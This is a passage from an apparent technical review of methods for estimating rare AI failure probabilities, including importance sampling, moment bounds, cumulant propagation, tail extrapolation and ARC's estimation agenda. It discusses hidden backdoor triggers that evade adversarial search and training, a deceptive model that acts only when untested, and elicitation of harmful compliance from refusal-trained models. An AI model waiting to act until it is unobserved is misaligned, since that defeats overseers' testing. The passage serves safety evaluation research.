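An unbiased estimate of p that can't be negative gives a lower bound on p through Markov's inequality. Because the estimate's average is p, it has at most a 1/20 chance of being 20p or more. So with at least 95% confidence, p is more than a twentieth of the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 10⁻⁶, p is above 5 × 10⁻⁸ at that confidence level. This holds for any number of samples and however unevenly the weights are spread.

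Repeating the procedure can tighten the bound. The chance that k independent estimates all reach c·p is at most 1/cᵏ. With five estimates, c only has to be 20^(1/5), or about 1.8, for 95% confidence that p is at least the smallest estimate divided by c. This helps only if none of the five estimates is zero or far too low.

The argument applies to raw ITGIS estimates and to the estimates of Angell and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. It doesn't strictly apply to MHIS, which uses an estimated constant, or to any estimate adjusted with Wu and Hilton's fit. It doesn't apply at all to splitting in activation space. Parulekar and Liu point out that the extreme activations their sampler reaches may not correspond to any possible input, so a positive estimate doesn't show that the model can fail.

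A tester who picks the highest of many estimates also has to correct for that selection. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the divisor rises from 20 to 500. The Phi-4 estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ then gives a lower bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the probability for that wording.

### When zero hits give an upper bound

Suppose a tester draws n inputs from Q and none of them fails. If no failing input has a weight D(x)/Q(x) above W, then Q(x) is at least D(x)/W for each of them. Adding these up, an input from Q fails with probability at least p/W. The 3/n rule limits that probability to about 3/n, so with 95% confidence

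p ≤ 3W/n.

This beats plain sampling only if W is below 1, so Q must make every failing input more likely than D does, including the ones nobody has thought of. In the example with six letters, suppose a tester knows that any failing input contains at least four "a"s. The largest possible weight is then 0.2⁴ × 1.8² ≈ 0.0052, and a thousand clean runs give a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, almost 200 times lower than the 0.3% from plain sampling. Without that knowledge, the largest weight is 34, for an input with no "a"s, and the bound rises to 10%.

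A tester can easily guard against a badly chosen Q by flipping a fair coin for each input to decide whether to draw it from D or Q. No weight can then exceed 2, and n clean runs give a bound of 6/n. Each coin flip has to apply to a whole input or answer. Mixing two models equally at every token, as Angell and colleagues allow, limits the weight only to 2 per token, or about 10⁶⁰ for a 200-token answer. Switching back to the original model after five tokens lowers this limit to 2⁵ = 32.

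With a W of 1/1,000, the coding firm that requires p ≤ 10⁻⁸ would need 300,000 clean runs instead of 300 million. But it would have to prove that every failing input is at least 1,000 times likelier under Q, and it doesn't know which inputs would set off a hidden trigger.

### What a search proves

Adversarial search can use any strategy, including human ingenuity, other AI models and gradients, because it doesn't have to keep track of probabilities. But finding a failing input x only shows that the probability of failure is at least D(x), the probability of that input, which is usually negligible. If an input has 25 tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000, its probability is 10⁻⁷⁵, and a billion such inputs add up to only 10⁻⁶⁶. As Eshra and colleagues note, red-teaming, as this kind of testing is usually called, shows where and how a model fails but doesn't measure how likely failure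 is under an independently chosen distribution.

A failing input found by adversarial search can be a good starting point for importance sampling. Suppose a tester suspects that only three of the input's 25 tokens matter. The tester keeps those three fixed, redraws the other 22 at random, and finds that 50 out of 100 new inputs fail. With 95% confidence, at least 41% of all such inputs fail. The three fixed tokens have a joint probability of 10⁻⁹, so p is at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights.

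A search that finds nothing puts no upper limit on p, however long it runs, unless it covers every input or draws from a distribution for which the tester can limit W. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to an input. If one particular hash counts as failure, no feasible search will find a failing input. But if we treat the hash as random, we can easily estimate the probability of failure as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

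The same problem arises at probabilities that could matter in deployment. Suppose failure means that the first 40 bits are all zero, which should happen about once in 10¹² inputs. Finding an input with 39 zeros doesn't help a search find one with 40, so a clever search does no better than random guessing.

Moments can give an upper bound here without any search. If each of the 40 bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and they are all uncorrelated, the number of zeros has a mean of 20 and a variance of 10. Failure requires 40 zeros, which is √40 standard deviations above the mean, so Cantelli's inequality bounds its probability by 1/41, or about 2.4%. This bound is extremely loose and relies on an unproved assumption about SHA-256, but a failed search gives no upper bound.

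Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032 is less artificial. If forged documents that almost convince the model leave its output unchanged, neither gradients nor splitting levels can guide the search. Importance sampling would then return zero, as it would for a model with no trigger.

The same limitation affects adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. Wu and Hilton explain that lowering an importance-sampling estimate by gradient descent is essentially the same as adversarial training. This is because, with a smooth version of F(x), the gradient of the estimate with respect to the model's parameters is a weighted average over the sampled inputs, and most of it comes from inputs on which the model fails or nearly fails. If the sample contains no such inputs, training has almost nothing to correct. Adversarial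 training could therefore remove every failure that the search can find and leave the 2032 behaviour intact.

Estimates based on activations don't have this weakness, and Wu and Hilton see them as a possible new way to make rare failures less likely. In principle, a developer could also train a model to lower its moment bound, for example by increasing the whitened distance to the failure region. But if the moments came from samples that contained no triggers, the bound could fall while the trigger still worked.

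### The gap between the lower and upper bounds

Sampling and search give lower bounds on p, while moments give upper bounds. The table shows the gap between these bounds for a test-bed target with a true probability of 10⁻⁹. Each sampling method uses 65,536 runs, and the moment bounds assume Gaussian activations with known moments.

| Evidence | Bound on p | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
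| One failing input of 25 tokens, as above | p ≥ D(x) | 10⁻⁷⁵ | Certain |
| An unbiased estimate that happens to be exactly right | p ≥ estimate/20 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 95% |
| No failures in plain sampling | p ≤ 3/n | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 95% |
| Mean, covariance and a kurtosis of at most 3 in the nearest direction | Kurtosis bound | 1.6 × 10⁻³ at best | Certain if the moments are correct |
| Mean and covariance | p ≤ 1/(1 + d²) | 2.7 × 10⁻² at best | Certain if the moments are correct |

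As long as the sampler can find failures, the lower bound from a good estimate is 20 times too low, however rare the failures are. Otherwise, the estimate and the lower bound are both zero. The two-moment upper bound gets looser as failures get rarer. It is at least 5,200 times too high when the true probability is 10⁻⁵, and at least 27 million times too high when it is 10⁻⁹.

A lower bound can justify rejecting a model but not accepting one. For the coding firm, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ is enough to reject the model, because p must then be at least 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is five times the firm's limit. An estimate of 10⁻¹² could come from a perfectly safe model or from one with a common trigger among inputs the sampler never drew.

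## How much better are estimates that give up the guarantee?

A developer can use the same set of moments to compute either a moment bound, which is the highest the failure probability could possibly be, or an estimate of its most plausible value, which comes with no guarantee.

A guaranteed bound and an estimate can be far apart, as in the logical formula used earlier to illustrate why exact moments are hard to compute. The formula has three brackets, and a random setting of its variables makes each bracket true with probability 7/8. Let failure mean that the whole formula is true. Given only those three probabilities, the probability of failure could be as high as 7/8, because the brackets might all be false on the same settings. Treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or 67%, and the true value is 62.5%. With a hundred such brackets, the bound would still be 7/8,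 but the estimate would fall to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The Alignment Research Center points out that this kind of estimate is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas. It can be badly wrong for a formula that someone selected because it is easy to satisfy.

For a score with a known mean and variance, the natural guess is a Gaussian. It has the highest entropy of all distributions with those two moments, so using it adds roughly the fewest assumptions beyond them. At a threshold of t = 6, the Gaussian estimate is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, while Cantelli's bound is 2.7%. But giving up the guarantee doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. If the score follows the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution that Parulekar and Liu assumed for activations, the failure probability is 0.029%. Cantelli's bound is then about 90 times too high, and the Gaussian estimate is about 300,000 times too low. A good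 estimate needs either more information about the tail than two moments provide, or a reason to think that the tail is thin.

### Building new samples out of old ones

Wu and Hilton get more information about the tail from one assumption, that two parts of the activation vector are independent. Their estimator, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, runs the model on 65,536 random inputs, records the final activations and whitens them. It then splits each whitened vector into the two parts, a and b. Part a is the component along the line from the mean to the nearest point of the target's failure region, the same line used to measure the whitened distance. Part b is the component in the other 511 directions.

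Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but the method also assumes they are independent. It can therefore pair the a from any input with the b from any other, so n real samples yield n² synthetic ones, here about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the fraction of synthetic vectors that fall in the failure region.

A computer can count the failures without testing all 4.3 billion pairs of a and b. Because the failure region is convex, the values of a that produce a failure with a given b form a single interval. The computer sorts the 65,536 values of a once, then uses a quick search for each b to count how many lie in its interval.

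Suppose a and b are each unusually large on one input in 1,000, and failure requires both to be large. The real samples contain about 66 inputs with large a and 66 with large b, but probably none with both. The synthetic samples contain about 66 × 66 ≈ 4,300 failures out of 4.3 billion, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶. This is correct if a and b are independent, but the estimate is still 10⁻⁶ if the network never makes both large on the same input, in which case the true probability is zero.

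The gain also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton work through the case where a and b are independent Gaussians. If failure depends on a alone, recombining adds nothing, and it takes about 1/p samples to see a failure, or a billion for p = 10⁻⁹. If a and b matter equally, about 1/√p samples are enough, or 32,000 for the same p, because each part only has to reach a value with probability around √p. If b has twice the weight of a, it takes about 1/p^(5/9) samples, or 100,000.

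On the test bed, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than guessing but worse than importance sampling. The table shows average losses after Wu and Hilton's fit to known answers, with typical errors in brackets.

| Model | Constant guess | Gaussian Logit Difference | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Better of the two importance samplers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 (factor of 13) | 2.36 (11) | 1.70 (7) | 1.37 (4.4) |
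| 2 layers | 2.59 (14) | 2.50 (12) | 2.09 (9) | 1.65 (5.9) |
| 4 layers | 2.62 (14) | 2.48 (12) | 2.16 (9) | 1.48 (5.3) |

The method beat both samplers in only one of the 24 pairings of model and input distribution, Spanish text on the 1-layer model. On hexadecimal text, its loss on the 4-layer model was 2.43, barely better than the 2.48 from a constant guess. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off while still worse than the samplers'. An uneven split between a and b would stop mattering with enough samples, so they attribute the plateau to the independence assumption. The method does need less compute, because it uses one set of 65,536 runs for all 256 targets in a pairing, whereas the samplers need new runs for each target.

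Without the fit, its estimates are mostly too high, and Parulekar and Liu found that the excess is largest for the rarest targets. They attribute this to heavy tails and outlying dimensions that survive whitening. An estimator that is usually too high may suit a cautious auditor, but it isn't an upper bound, because it can still be too low for the target the auditor cares about.

Even so, the estimator's typical error of a factor of seven to nine is far smaller than that of the two-moment bound, which would be at least 5,200 times too high on every target in the test bed if the activations were Gaussian. The comparison slightly favors the estimator because its errors are measured after the fit.

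### Working the moments out from the weights

Quadratic Logit Decomposition has to run the model on sampled inputs to get activations, so it can miss a hidden trigger that never appears in the sample. Wu and colleagues instead use cumulant propagation, which calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from the weights, without running the model.

Cumulants contain the same information as moments, but they separate out what each order adds. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a single score with mean zero, the third cumulant is E[X³] and the fourth is E[X⁴] − 3E[X²]². The five example scores from the start have a fourth central moment of 32.8 and a variance of 4, so their fourth cumulant is 32.8 − 48 = −15.2. The general definition takes the average of a product and expands it over every way of dividing the factors into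 groups, with one cumulant, written κ, for each group. For two and three quantities this gives

E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X,Y],

E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y,Z] + κ[Y]κ[X,Z] + κ[Z]κ[X,Y] + κ[X,Y,Z].

A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third order up. A list of low-order cumulants therefore describes a Gaussian plus a few corrections, which is convenient if the real distribution is nearly Gaussian.

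To follow the calculation through one layer, take two neurons whose inputs z₁ and z₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The method treats them as jointly Gaussian and applies the ReLU, r = max(0, z):

- The mean of each output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.
- The average of r² is 1/2, so the variance of each output is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.
- The covariance of the outputs is roughly the covariance of the inputs multiplied by the average slope of each ReLU. Each slope is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so this gives 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact value for Gaussian inputs is 0.0258.

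The next layer takes weighted sums, and this step is exact. A neuron that receives 2r₁ − r₂ has mean 0.798 − 0.399 = 0.399 and variance 4 × 0.341 + 0.341 − 4 × 0.025 ≈ 1.60. The method then treats this neuron as Gaussian too and repeats the procedure until it reaches the output.

That last step is wrong with only two inputs, because the neuron's value is exactly 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative. This happens about 27% of the time, whereas a Gaussian with nonzero variance has zero probability of being exactly 0. But the value of a neuron that adds up 256 inputs with random weights is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider.

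Third-order cumulants correct some of the remaining error, and they matter most in the tail. For a standardised score with third cumulant κ₃ and a threshold of 3, the Gaussian probability plus the leading correction is

0.00135 + 0.0059κ₃.

A third cumulant (κ₃) of only 0.2 nearly doubles the estimate, to 0.0025. If κ₃ is −0.3, the formula gives −0.0004, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen because the formula is a truncated series, which need not correspond to any actual distribution.

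A layer of width 256 has almost 17 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordering, but Wu and colleagues found a factorised form that needs only about as many numbers as a covariance matrix. They also found that cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are much larger than the others, so the method has to calculate those more carefully. If it does, and tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. In a version without these refinements, the error did not fall with width.

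The rare-event tests used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. A step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise replaced the last ReLU, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Cumulant propagation with cumulants up to the third order took about as much arithmetic per estimate as 5,695 ordinary runs of the network. That many runs can't measure probabilities much below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, around 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, no method was much more accurate than estimating zero every time.

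One of the alternatives estimated the third cumulants by sampling and then extrapolated in the same way. It did better than fitting a Gaussian to the samples but worse than cumulant propagation, so computing the cumulants from the weights must be more accurate than sampling them with the same amount of compute.

A moment bound from the same information would be far less accurate than the estimate. Third moments alone can't improve a bound, which leaves Cantelli's, based on only the mean and variance. If a roughly Gaussian neuron exceeds its threshold with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, where Cantelli's bound is 4.4%. That is about 25,000 times too high, while the estimate is typically within 30% of the true probability.

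These results depend on conditions that no deployed model meets. The weights were random and independent, the inputs were Gaussian, and both the theory and the tests concern the average error over many networks, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. The method also does worse in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and when they included fourth-order cumulants, the method began to do worse than sampling at eight hidden layers for ordinary averages. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but their unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

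Training is the biggest obstacle. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and the method would have to know which ones to track. A hidden trigger could show up only in cumulants that the current method drops. The center hopes to supply the missing information as "advice" updated at every training step. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step.

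### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Other estimators work on full-size language models because they ignore the internal calculation and extrapolate from a trend in the outputs. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model responds to it with a particular harmful answer. Many queries that look safe after one answer have a small but measurable elicitation probability, and in a large deployment most of the risk often comes from the queries where it is highest.

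To forecast how high it will go, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score once the score is high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by a constant. For example, if the top 1% of queries start at p = 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴, the constant is 2, and the forecast is that the top 0.01% start at 10⁻² and the top 0.001% at 10⁻¹.

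The tests used up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. Forecasts from 900 queries of the highest probability in a deployment of 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

Their baseline estimates the tail from two moments, using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and assuming that the scores are Gaussian. Both this baseline and the line through the top ten scores were used to forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a high threshold that few or no queries in the evaluation set had crossed. The line was much more accurate, though it used only ten scores. It was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the Gaussian estimate by a factor of between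 2,000 and 11,000. For the worst query, the Gaussian estimate was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. A line through ten points is also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the interpretability company Goodfire, instead extrapolated from mixtures of two models: the small open model Qwen 3 4B and a version of it modified to remove its tendency to refuse. At each token, they mixed the two models' logits with weight α on the original, so that α = 1 gives the original model and α = 0 gives the unsafe one. They measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at values of α where compliance was common enough to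 count. Below a rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1. For instance, if the mixture complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate for the original model would be 10⁻⁵.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to distinguish requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest. It matched the accuracy of plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test measures how well the method ranks requests, and a method can rank them well even if its probabilities are all ten times too high or too low. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledge that the straight line they extrapolate is only an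 observed pattern, which may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is common.

Neither kind of extrapolation solves the problem of hidden triggers, because both rely on the tester's runs. Logit Path Extrapolation adds runs of a second model, but if the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, those runs are unlikely to reveal it either. An estimate computed from the weights might reveal it, which is a large part of why the Alignment Research Center pursues one.

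### The case for best guesses

The Alignment Research Center has also supported work on proofs by Gross and colleagues, whose shorter proofs gave much looser limits than checking every input did. The center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with an understanding of what happens inside a network. It offers "heuristic explanations", mathematical accounts of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof, as a way past problems like these loose limits. The center expects its estimators to do substantially better on trained networks than any worst-case guarantee it will be able to state.

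Part of the argument is that rare failures often require several things to go wrong together, which lowers a bound very little. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a detector flags an action only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. A separate feature of the model makes the action too large in each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100. Assuming the features are independent, the probability of failure is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. A valid bound based only on the 20 individual probabilities could be no lower than 1%.

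The center also argues that the estimates don't have to be accurate. A catastrophic action is usually complicated, so a well-behaved model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model that tries to act only when nobody is testing it will sometimes misjudge whether it is being tested, so its failure probability is far higher, even if it is still tiny. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still distinguish 10⁻⁴⁰ from 10⁻¹², whereas a two-moment bound of a few percent on both models could not.

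It is unclear how to build such an estimator. Methods that pass a simple distribution from layer to layer, such as cumulant propagation, discard information about how the network computed each number. The earlier example of a scrambled bit that two layers both calculate shows how wrong the resulting estimate can be. The center sees a dilemma in the obvious remedy, which is to model all the layers together. If the model of the activations includes combinations that no input could produce, a network that checks its own calculations will appear to fail those checks some of the time. If the model includes only combinations that some input does produce, it amounts to a distribution over real inputs, and it can give a failure a positive probability only if it contains a failing input.

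That second option rules out some sensible estimates. Suppose a function on N inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of its average is 1/(2N). But a distribution over real inputs gives an average above 0 only if someone has found an input where the function is 1, so otherwise the estimate would have to be 0.

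The center suggests keeping only a list of moments and accepting that no distribution may match them, as long as nobody can find the contradiction. It names the sum-of-squares method as a model. For example, suppose three fair coins each score +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the average product of each pair is −1/2, so each pair disagrees 75% of the time. The matrix of these second moments has eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so it passes the positive semidefinite test. Yet no three coins can behave like this, because at most two of the three pairs can disagree on any toss, so the average rate of disagreement can't exceed two-thirds. Exposing the contradiction takes a further test that uses higher moments or the fact that every coin is +1 or −1.

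Sum-of-squares bounds already allow impossible lists of this kind, so they are looser but still valid. The estimator the center has in mind would choose one plausible list and estimate the failure probability from it.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that an estimator that works from the weights can match any other estimation method, provided it is also given a record of how training produced those weights. They admit that this is bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without running any games between them.

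If such estimators existed, developers could train models to lower the estimate, even for events too rare to occur in an ordinary training run. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used an estimate this way to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because errors in the estimate don't average out across training steps as sampling errors do. Training on an estimate is also a safety risk, because it rewards anything that lowers the estimate, including changes that only make it less accurate. Lowering a valid bound computed from certified moments, however, always lowers the limit on the true probability.

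### Objections from inside

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who used to work there. Matolcsi doubts that low probability estimation, as the center pursues it, will become useful. He points out that Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method closest to the center's ideas, performed worse than importance sampling, which he regards as a negative result for the programme. Later results on random networks are more encouraging, but they don't concern trained models.

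A deeper objection is that some of the information needed for an estimate isn't in the network. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, where each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, and if the three properties always came together, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so studying the model's weights may not reveal it.

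Matolcsi also gives an example of the kind of question a mature method would have to answer. If someone sends ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary, how likely is it to write at least a hundred words in reply and end with a particular death threat? So many unlikely routes lead to that ending that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web as it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds.

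The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, that correlation should be in its weights, where an estimator could find it. The center doesn't expect to do better than the model on correlations it hasn't learned. This may be enough for a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity, because such a model must have learned something about when the opportunity will come. The center adds that training proves the relevant information can be found with a feasible amount of compute, since selecting the network's weights took no more compute than training. It hopes to start from an estimate that treats the network as random and update it alongside training.

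Matolcsi finds the standard unclear. It could refer to whatever is implicit in the weights, but he writes that after a year at the center he still can't explain what it would mean for a model to know the probability of that death threat in this sense. It could instead refer to a belief the model uses when it plans, such as how likely its chosen signal is to appear. The problem is then to extract a belief from a model that may want to hide it, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge and which was an open problem before anyone proposed low probability estimation. He doubts that following distributions through the layers would help, because the belief is present in the one run where the model makes its plan. The reply also concedes a lot about ordinary failures, since a model probably has no idea how often strange prompts will make it misbehave, and an estimator that only matches the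 model's knowledge may be unable to estimate this either.

In a comment on another post in the series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who has since returned to ARC writes that in 2026 it has much clearer answers to most of the questions raised there than it had in 2025. The researcher isn't sure critics will find the new answers more comforting, but calls them "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" and expects the programme to succeed or fail faster as a result.
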